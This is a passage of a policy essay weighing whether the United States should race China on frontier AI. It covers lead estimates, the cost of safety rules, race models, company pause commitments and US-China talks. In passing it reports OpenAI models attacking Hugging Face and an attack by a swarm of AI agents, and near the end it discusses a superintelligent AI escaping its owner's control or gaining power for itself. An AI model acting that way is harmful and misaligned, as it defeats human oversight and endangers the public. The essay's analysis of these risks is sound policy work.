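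Ding's cases are about economic power, and some military technologies work differently. The atomic bomb changed the balance of power without spreading through the economy, and a state can use a cyberweapon even if the rest of its economy hasn't changed. Also, none of the technologies he studied did the research that improved it. If AI does, the past may be a poor guide to how quickly its effects arrive. Ding discounts this possibility partly because people have told him since 2017 that AI as capable as humans was two years away. "It's always two years away from being two years away," he says in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, though he adds that forecasting technology is very difficult. Failed predictions are a good reason to doubt the next one, but AI systems have improved a great deal since 2017.

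The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow effects. They call AI a normal technology, meaning that it may change the world as electricity did, but only as fast as people and institutions learn to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades and advises governments to promote adoption and make society more resilient. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, disagrees. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) writes that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology" if it advances as much as he expects.

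Someone can reject the race without favouring restraint. Narayanan also thinks the world is on track to deal with catastrophic risks, though there is work to do. Someone who agrees with him would see little strategic advantage at stake, but also little danger for a pause to prevent. Aschenbrenner forecasts superintelligence, which would increase both the strategic stakes and the danger.

Which country leads in AI adoption depends on the measure. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in November 2025 that 26.3% of working-age Americans and 15.4% of working-age Chinese used AI, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Because China's population is much larger, it still had more users, about 150 million compared with 58 million in the United States. Ding's theory would give more weight to the share than to the total, since it concerns how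 thoroughly a technology has spread. But the survey counts anyone who uses AI, whether to rewrite an email or to run a factory, and does not measure profits or output. China may also have an advantage in spreading its models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that they are cheaper to deploy and give users more control over their own data.

### How quickly leads have closed

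Arbel and Tokson make a different objection to premise 1. They argue that the competition has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon, which ended when somebody landed there. Military AI will keep improving, they say, and each advance will spread to rivals that have the means to copy it. They expect commercial leads to be short too, because customers can switch between similar models when one becomes cheaper or better.

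Their main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which does better on hard problems by working through them at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and revealed little about its methods. But competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach successfully. Chinese developers had taken much longer to match GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Aschenbrenner noted that Yi-Large, a Chinese model that seemed to be in the same class, came out more than a year after GPT-4.

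Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and these two measure different things. Yi-Large matched GPT-4 in an overall ranking based on users' preferences, while R1 showed that DeepSeek had mastered a new method. Release dates also leave out any better models that companies have finished but not released. Still, both gaps were far shorter than the 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War comparison. A four-month gap could be decisive only if progress became much faster than in 2024.

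Rivals also learn directly from the leader's models through distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of another company's model. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They conclude that an American company that speeds up may speed up its competitors too. But a follower that depends on copying may find it hard to overtake the leader, so the same evidence also fits a small but persistent American lead.

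Some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those Arbel and Tokson mention in stealth aircraft and in the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and practical knowledge that is hard to write down. Ideas about AI spread more easily, through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. Frontier AI needs both ideas and chips, so the United States might keep a long lead in computing power but only a short one in algorithms. A method like o1's matters because it lets Chinese companies compete on ideas.

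Aschenbrenner agrees that the secrets leak. In 2024 he thought that China could easily steal the key algorithms from American companies, and that an expert could explain them in an hour-long call. He proposed much better security as the remedy, but Arbel and Tokson doubt that anyone can prevent the leaks, and think that espionage would increase in a true race.

Arbel and Tokson also disagree with Aschenbrenner about what would happen once AI could improve itself. They say that returns to technological effort usually diminish, that electricity and hardware will limit growth, and that China would catch up soon after its own systems began improving themselves. Aschenbrenner accepts that returns diminish but thinks research effort would grow faster than they do. Finding out who is right would require measuring how much faster models improve as AI takes over the research, with computing power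 held constant.

### What the events of 2026 favour

The hacking abilities of Mythos Preview count against the view that AI affects national power only after decades of adoption. Within months of one company building the model, governments had to consider its effects on security. AI is writing a growing share of code, as Aschenbrenner predicted, but this is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect the delays to come when businesses and institutions try to use the technology. If the gap between American and Chinese models widened as automated research grew, that would be much stronger evidence for a decisive advantage.

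Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reviews the essay's dated forecasts and finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to treat superintelligence as an urgent matter of national security, but the United States loosened its export controls, and Transformer relays a report that China had approved purchases of more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A government convinced that a few months' lead could decide the fate of the free world would be very unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware to close the gap. The US government may be making a mistake, but its conduct is more consistent with believing that leading in AI is valuable than with believing that trailing would be fatal.

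Even a long lead would give a country power only if it could control the AI it built. Part of Bostrom's question was whether a superintelligent system could gain a decisive advantage for itself. Arbel and Tokson call it extraordinarily reckless to deploy such a system before anyone can reliably align it, and Aschenbrenner says a country might have to stop for six months in the middle of the acceleration to make sure its AI was safe. He wants a two-year lead largely so that the United States would have time for such a pause. A country that used up its lead by going faster would not have that time, and might end up with a system that served no country's interests.

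## Whether restraint would cost the lead

Restraint can mean anything from filing a safety report to shutting down every large training run. Premise 2 of the strategic-advantage argument, that a country which held back would lose its lead, is easy to believe of a long shutdown but hard to believe of a safety report. For measures in between, whether the premise holds depends on how long the measure would delay the country and how large its lead is. The United States' lead over China seemed small in 2026. Sacks put it at six to nine months in June, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). In December some experts put it at only about 90 days, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

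### From reporting to a halt

Reporting is the mildest measure. Companies publish their safety policies and tell the government about serious incidents, which takes staff time but does not delay training runs. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a forum post on this question, lists incident reporting among the measures the United States can take without slowing its progress.

Outside testing delays a model only if its developer has to wait for the results. Amodei wants evaluators to work inside AI companies, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. They would follow training as it happened, so they might not delay a finished model unless they found a problem.

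If a company has to delay a release, it loses revenue, but its own researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. The US government already imposes such delays. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, occasionally slows the release of new models, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but doesn't say how long those delays lasted. The June ban on two Anthropic models lasted a couple of weeks.

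Delaying releases does little about the danger from models that companies use only internally, where AI would be building its successors. Slower training would address that danger but give up much more of the lead. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. If China kept its present pace, even one year would erase the American lead under every 2026 estimate. His claim that coordinated pacing would preserve the lead therefore depends on China slowing down too, either by agreement or because something holds it back.

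In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called the warning that China would jump ahead "absolutely correct", and proposed that a country with a two-year lead might spend six months of it on safety. The same share, a quarter, would be about six to ten weeks of a six-to-nine-month lead, or about three weeks of a 90-day lead.

Each month of a halt shortens a country's lead by a month, as long as its rival can keep advancing on its own. A country with a 90-day lead could halt for about three months before its rival caught up.

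### Alexander's estimate

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to calculate how much safety rules would reduce the American lead in AI. He starts with computing power, because he thinks a model's quality depends mainly on how much computing power is used to train it. The United States had about ten times as much as China, which he equates with a lead of one to two years.

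Alexander then estimates the cost of the main proposals of that time. They would have required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could hack infrastructure or help someone make biological weapons. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, did similar tests on budgets that he guesses at $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes OpenAI would spend $25 million on the same work. Since he expects GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for outside audits and chips that reveal their location, which he expected to be the next demands.

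If training cost 2% more, the United States could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of ten times as large. Assuming each doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time, this would use up just under 1% of the lead, or three to six days of a lead of one to two years. Even if the rules raised training costs by 20%, they would use up only about 8% of the lead. They would have to double the cost of training to use up a large share, about 30%.

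Alexander's first input has held up. In September 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, still put China's computing power at about a tenth of America's, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). But the resulting lead was shorter than one to two years. In testimony to a House committee, Chan put Chinese models "several months or more" behind. The shorter lead doesn't increase the delay from Alexander's rules, but it leaves the United States less time for anything stricter.

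A bigger problem is that he mostly counts financial costs. A company with billions to spend can hire more evaluators, but it cannot recover the weeks it spent waiting for them.

### A worked example: six weeks of testing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an American company finishes a new model every six months and leads a Chinese rival by nine months. A new rule gives outside evaluators six weeks with each model before its release.

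If a company with a nine-month lead trains its next model while evaluators spend six weeks testing the current one, every release comes six weeks late, but the delays do not accumulate. Its lead in released models falls to seven and a half months and stays there. Its lead in what it can build does not change, as long as its researchers are allowed to use the model being tested.

If all training has to stop during the test, each model takes seven and a half months instead of six, and the company loses six weeks of its lead with every model. A rival nine months behind would catch up after six models, or 45 months, and one three months behind would catch up after two models, or 15 months.

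Two rules that both require six weeks of testing can therefore have very different effects. The example also partly supports critics who say that delay compounds. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If both companies finished a model every three months and training still stopped for each test, the rival would catch up in 27 months instead of 45. Each month of delay would also put a company further behind than before. A regulator could avoid much of this by requiring the full test only when a model was much more capable than the last one tested.

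### Talent, capital and rules that grow

Another common objection, published by the Hoover Institution, is that strict rules may drive talent and investment abroad, possibly to rivals. Talent does move between countries. For example, the founder of the Chinese company Moonshot AI earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, interned at Google and Meta, then turned down a job at Apple and returned to China, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. But his case is weak evidence against safety rules, because nothing in CEPA's account suggests that he left to escape them.

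A company that moved to China for lighter regulation would also fail to find it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese companies must submit their training data and models for extensive vetting before release, which is far more burdensome than anything in Trump's order on AI. It thinks this shows that a country can regulate and still compete, not that regulation caused China to catch up. This is decent evidence about checks before release, but weak evidence about slower training, which the vetting does not require.

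Some opponents accept that the first rules impose little burden but fear the ones that will follow. Alexander concedes that activists start with small requests and move on to larger ones, but answers that the next requests were not very burdensome either, and that most people who want a pause want a mutual one. A year later the requests had grown faster than he expected. Amodei's November 2026 outline for legislation includes risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, which fit Alexander's estimate reasonably well. It also includes speed limits on self-improvement and pacing of the frontier, which go beyond that estimate. Amodei gave faster progress and the attack by a swarm of AI agents as his reasons, so refusing the earlier rules probably would not have prevented the later demands. Alexander also thinks that small rules now could prevent larger ones, because governments overreact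 after a disaster.

Alexander is more worried about rules on the use of AI. A Colorado law, for example, required schools, hospitals and businesses that make decisions with AI to assess its effects every year. He fears that such duties would put small organisations off using AI, while China hopes to win by applying slightly weaker models more widely. If Ding is right that power comes from adoption, these duties could reduce the American lead more than any test of a frontier model.

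In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2025) argues that safeguards help adoption because the Chinese government can order people to use AI, while Americans have to trust it first. Only 39% of Americans see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 83% of people in China. In one survey, 81% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its responsible use. They may not use AI more once such laws exist, though, and laws that burden organisations could discourage them from adopting it. Still, rules that protect customers could plausibly increase adoption.

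### Restraint that protects a lead

Some limits on AI work slow a rival more than they slow the country that imposes them. One is better security for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, so a single theft could wipe out a lead that safety rules would have left intact. Tight security makes a company's work somewhat slower and less convenient. But Alexander points out that securing a data centre so a hostile AI can't hack its way out also makes it harder for Chinese spies to hack their way in, and that people worried about AI safety have pushed hardest for such security.

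Chip export controls slow frontier AI development in China while restraining American chipmakers, who give up sales. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and credits the controls with helping to preserve democracies' lead in it. Chan also says that the controls and a shortage of capital constrain Chinese companies.

Alexander uses projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to compare chip sales with safety rules. Without smuggling, the United States would have added 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. The ratio would fall to ten if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and to about two if the government also allowed direct sales of advanced chips to China. By the conversion used above, going from ten to two would reduce the lead by about 70%, while his list of safety rules would reduce it by less than 1%. The comparison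 is rough, because the projections cover only newly added chips and a lead depends on other things too, but the gap is so large that it is hard to dispute that chip sales would reduce the lead more.

Alexander finds it strange that Sacks opposed safety regulation on the grounds that it would help China while working to loosen chip export controls. Supporters of chip sales usually argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Alexander replies that China is determined to make its own chips anyway and would use American chips alongside them. When he wrote, every proposal to allow direct sales had failed, though he warned that people kept reviving the idea. The US government has since loosened the controls.

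Export controls might also make agreed restraint harder to reach. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Chips that reveal their location would help inspectors check an agreement and customs officers catch smugglers.

A country can also let its companies develop a dangerous ability but keep it from spreading. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* counts limits on publishing research and sharing weights among the rules that would slow foreign progress more than American progress. But such limits would also prevent outside researchers from checking the work or building on it.

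### Whether slowing the leader slows the follower

If Chinese companies learn much of what they know from American models, even ordinary restraint might reduce the American lead less than it seems to. ChinaTechNews relays an analysis that compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls, who slows down when the boat does. The connection is distillation, in which Chinese models are trained on American models' answers. Sheehan attributes China's reliance on distillation to its shortage of computing power.

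*America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, points to a tension between two popular claims that the same people sometimes make: that Chinese companies progress by copying American models, and that China would overtake the United States if America slowed down. It asks whether, if the first claim is true, the United States could slow the whole field without a treaty.

The evidence for such dependence is thin, as the essay acknowledges. It consists of a few social media posts and one researcher's rough guess at how much Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 owed to American models. The essay also credits Chinese companies with techniques that American ones now use. CEPA adds that Kimi K3 was reportedly the first open-weight model to beat proprietary ones on a major coding benchmark, which a pure copy would be unlikely to do. If American companies gave them less to copy, Chinese companies would also have more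 reason to do their own research. The dependence probably means that a modest slowdown would lose less of the lead, but relying on it during a long halt would be risky. In the worked example, if each delay also slowed the rival by half as much, the nine-month lead would last for twelve models instead of six.

The effect of restraint on the lead also depends on what the leader slows. Distillation requires a model that outsiders can query. If American companies released models later but kept working at full speed internally, Chinese companies would have less to copy and the American lead might even grow. That would suit a government whose main fear is China, but it would do nothing about AI systems that improve themselves inside a company.

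### The cryptography research of 2026

In 2026 the US government itself asked for unilateral restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

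According to VandeHei, the companies believed they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. This alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it.

Accounts differ on whether the companies paused. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all of them did. Wheatley, who relies partly on Reuters, reports that Anthropic paused in October and Google and OpenAI in November. The joint statement announces no pause. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods unpublished. They are also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

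The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. According to Wheatley, the NSA was considering going further by requiring researchers to obtain security clearances before continuing, which could shut foreign employees out of work they had written themselves. The security expert Christopher Soghoian objected that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

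Both sides worried about China. Officials feared that it would steal the results, which is a reason to produce fewer of them, while critics of the pause feared that Chinese companies would use the time to catch up. If two companies found the weaknesses independently, a third with similar models could probably do so too, which favours Goldwasser's view.

Secrecy only has to last until banks, governments and websites have replaced the weak cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the change in their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, but many other organisations will probably be slower. If Chinese companies are only about 90 days behind, they may find the weaknesses before everyone is ready. Restricting access to the findings gains some time and does little to reduce the American lead, since the companies keep what they have learned. A pause leaves less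 for a spy to steal, but it postpones the discovery of further weaknesses that defenders need to know about.

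## Whether rivals would hold back, and whether their lead would be worse

Premise 3 of the strategic-advantage argument is that if a country held back, its rivals would carry on. Premise 4 is that a rival's lead would be worse than the added danger of continuing. Supporters usually defend the two separately, the first with evidence about Beijing's intentions and the second with evidence about its political system. But the premises affect each other, because the more each side fears the other's victory, the more risk it will accept to prevent it, and the less likely it is to hold back.

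### A race in which safety costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Because safety slows a team down, its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so if the winner chose 0.4, there is a 60% chance of a disaster. A disaster is equally bad for every team.

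The model also includes enmity, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 1 therefore finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, while one with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, but this encourages the others to cut theirs.

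Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.2 ahead of the second team. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If enmity is 1, it would rather win with almost no safety than lose, so the leader cannot choose a safety level above 0.2 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, because the second team would have to go below 0.2 to overtake it and would do no better than by letting the leader win. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can choose complete safety. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

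More teams make the race more dangerous because the runner-up is likely to be closer behind the leader. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average gap between the top two is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The average chance of disaster therefore rises from 67% to 83%. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that extra teams and extra enmity do the most harm when taking risks matters more than capability, since the gaps in capability are then small.

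Information can also increase the danger. In the same example, if two teams know nothing about either team's capability, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If they know both teams' capabilities, the chance rises to 67%. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much it would have to cut safety to take the lead, and the leader has to respond.

Premise 4 is largely a claim that enmity ought to be high. When Vance warns that a pause could leave Americans enslaved under Chinese control, he describes an enmity close to 1. He may be right about how bad a Chinese victory would be, but in the model high enmity makes the race more dangerous whether or not it is justified. A government therefore cannot treat the risk of catastrophe as fixed when weighing it against a rival's victory. The model also gives some support to people who want a large lead so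 that they can use it for safety, because only a leader with a wide margin can do much safety work without being overtaken.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that each team chooses once, teams can't make agreements, and the first AI settles everything. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds, in which careful teams spend more and move more slowly, but the risk falls only on the teams that ignore safety. That assumption fits a faulty product that ruins its maker better than a loss of control that harms everyone.

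*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while a disaster could hit both. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, which seems to contradict the earlier finding about information. The findings probably differ because a team that chooses only once can use knowledge of a rival only to beat it, while firms that interact repeatedly can also use it to check whether the other has slowed down.

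### Whether racing is always the better choice

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find this structure in the case for racing to build human-level AI, and reject it. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare separately. Each prefers the stag, but a hunter who waits for it alone goes hungry. In the AI version, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this a trust dilemma and argue that superintelligence presents one.

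The value of a lead partly determines which description fits. The table uses invented numbers like those in the earlier test for holding back. A catastrophe counts as a loss of 1000, and its chance is 6% if both countries race, 5% if only one does and 1% if neither does. A country that races gains 20 in ordinary benefits. If only one country races, it also gains the value of a lead, and the other loses the same amount.

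| What the two countries do | Result for this country if a lead is worth 15 | Result if a lead is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | −10 | −10 |
| It races and the rival holds back | −15 | 0 |
| Both race | −40 | −40 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −65 | −80 |

If a lead is worth 15, a country whose rival holds back should hold back too, because holding back yields −10 and racing yields −15. This makes the situation a stag hunt. If a lead is worth 30, the country should race even when its rival holds back, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from one to the other when a lead is worth 20. People who disagree about whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma may therefore be disagreeing about how valuable a lead is, or how much danger one country creates by racing alone.

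In both columns, a country does much better by racing if its rival is sure to race, so a stag hunt doesn't justify holding back alone. Even with a lead worth 15, a country should hold back only if it is more than 83% sure that its rival will too. Supporters of the strategic-advantage argument can accept that the situation is a stag hunt and still say that nobody has given them reason to be that sure.

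In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival will race whatever it expects others to do, but in a stag hunt it races because it expects others to. A country that announces a race in a stag hunt therefore helps to make premise 3 true. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this one of their main objections to racing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. Governments have far more at stake than people playing a game, and they have advisers and more time to think. Still, the result suggests that export controls, which help to keep China behind, could lead it to take more risks to catch up.

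### What companies have done

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, mainly because it feared that pausing would leave frontier development to careless competitors. Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. Politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the strongest safeguards were probably beyond any single company, and it cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

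Competition explains only part of this. Even without competitors, a company that can't build a safeguard has to choose between stopping and continuing without it. But competition gives the company much more to lose by stopping, and it may have determined what Anthropic did about the problem.

Anthropic had already widened the exception to its old promise. Williams and Freund note that the first version of the policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, while the second allowed one if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. They explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if competitors did less, but now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

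An appendix to the policy describes how Anthropic will respond to competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay its own models until it does. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its models.

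Anthropic's promise to delay fits a stag hunt, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would speed up when its competitors became careful. The promise is also hard to trigger, because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it and the company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

Williams and Freund agreed that the collective action problem was real, but worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They said that, by its own logic, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. They also thought it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on safety. In November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a public statement against the company and cited the dropped promise as one of its reasons.

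The companies' employees have asked for a way to slow down together. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 of them published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing later, not a pause.

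The letter is good evidence that many people in the industry would rather slow down together than race. It doesn't show that their companies would keep to a slower pace once their competitors had accepted it. In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, each side prefers joint restraint to a race, so a company that intended to cheat would have had the same reason to sign.

Companies have still taken some steps alone. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, as it promised in September without waiting for its competitors. The White House accord that six companies signed later that month recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic also says it introduced its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse alone and at reasonable cost. The strategic-advantage argument is not an objection to measures like these, because they hardly slow a company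 down.

Some measures that are easy to adopt also spread. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed it. Amodei says competition for staff helps. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in those practices. The prospect of regulation may also have contributed, since California, New York and the European Union later required such policies. Voluntary copying is therefore weak evidence that competitors would follow Anthropic in something as demanding as a pause.

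OpenAI's response to its models' attack on Hugging Face shows how uncertain promises to pause development are. The company shut down the research model involved and restricted access to it. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the incident might have reached the risk level at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development, but that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. A company that judges for itself whether its promise applies can continue development without openly breaking that promise.

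### What governments have done

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents, while leaving chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). When Xi visited Washington that week, the two governments agreed to open a channel for such incidents and to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. But the White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

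On 26 September, the day Xi returned to Beijing, Trump ruled out closer AI cooperation with China. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He added that a leader does not "open it up". This is a sensible objection to sharing technology with a rival, but a weaker one to a joint limit, since two countries can agree to a limit without sharing their technology. A large lead also makes a small trial of such a limit less risky, so Trump's reason for refusing could equally support one.

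As of 17 November, the next round of talks between the United States and China had not taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent said either country should be able to warn the other promptly, but that neither had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Two days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management and that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

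An incident channel could prevent one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It does not slow either country's work, so agreeing to it is weak evidence that either would accept a limit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that "aggressive action together" is very difficult because they believe AI is valuable for global competition.

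China already restrains its AI companies in some ways without waiting for the United States. It vets models before release, and in October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and said one aim was to prevent misuse. So premise 3 is false if it means that China would accept no limits at all. But vetting comes after training, and export controls mainly slow the spread of technology to other countries. Neither shows that Beijing would slow the development of more powerful models.

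At the Washington summit, Xi said that people should keep AI "always under human control". He may have meant it, but saying so did not require him to give anything up. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators saw the American interest in talks as fear that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected further American controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If officials in Beijing think the same, they would probably treat an American slowdown as an opportunity, or suspect a trick, unless they could verify that the slowdown was real.

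The evidence therefore supports a limited version of premise 3. China would probably not slow frontier development just because the United States did. No one has tested whether it would slow down as part of an agreement, because Washington has not offered one.

### Whether anyone could check

In the stag hunt above, a country had to be 83% sure that its rival would hold back, and it is hard to be that sure of a promise nobody can check. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers do work that inspectors would have to monitor, says that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace progress across the frontier.

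Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would be separate from the rest of the economy. In their view, these are the conditions under which countries have successfully verified earlier agreements.

This fits a secret government project better than the frontier companies of 2026. These companies sell AI to businesses and also use it to build their next models, often on the same kind of chips. Inspectors could probably find a very large data centre from its buildings and power supply, but they would need access to the computers to know whether it was serving customers or improving a model. Better algorithms are even harder to detect, because a researcher can develop them without building anything visible.

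Inspection can also put the country that allows it at risk, because an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may see enough to help a rival catch up. Katzke and Futerman call this the tradeoff between transparency and security. A country that refused inspectors for this reason would look the same from outside as one that was cheating. Cheating is a reasonable worry, since the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons. These difficulties make a partial limit, perhaps on the largest training runs, more realistic than a ban on all research that could lead to superintelligence.

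### Whether a rival's victory would be worse

Even if China would not hold back, the United States has reason to race only if a Chinese lead would be worse than the added danger of racing. Amodei's fear of an authoritarian lead is well founded if the first country to build very powerful AI would dominate the others. An authoritarian government with such power could threaten other countries' independence, and its citizens would have few legal ways to stop it.

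If Chinese developers were less careful than American ones, a Chinese lead would also make an accident more likely. That added risk belongs in the estimate of the risk if the United States holds back, and including it in the strategic stake as well would count it twice.

*The Manhattan Trap* challenges premise 4 by accepting its most alarming assumptions. Katzke and Futerman suppose that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous for the country that starts it.

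War is one danger. A military advantage is decisive against a nuclear power only if it can defeat that power's nuclear forces. If American superintelligence could do this, China and Russia would have reason to stop the project before it was finished, while they could still defend themselves. They might risk a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. The rivals could fail to understand the stakes, the United States could keep the project secret, or the rivals could believe that they might still win the race. The first contradicts their assumptions, and they think the second is impossible for such a large project. The third requires a close race, which in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model leaves the leader little room for safety.

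Another danger is that an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if the AI's abilities grew extremely fast, because otherwise rivals would catch up. They think a loss of control is also most likely during such rapid growth, and a race would press developers to finish before they had adequate safeguards.

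The last danger they describe is that whoever controlled such a system would have enormous power inside the country as well as outside it, probably too much for courts and elections to restrain. Winning the race might therefore end the liberal democracy that the country had raced to protect.

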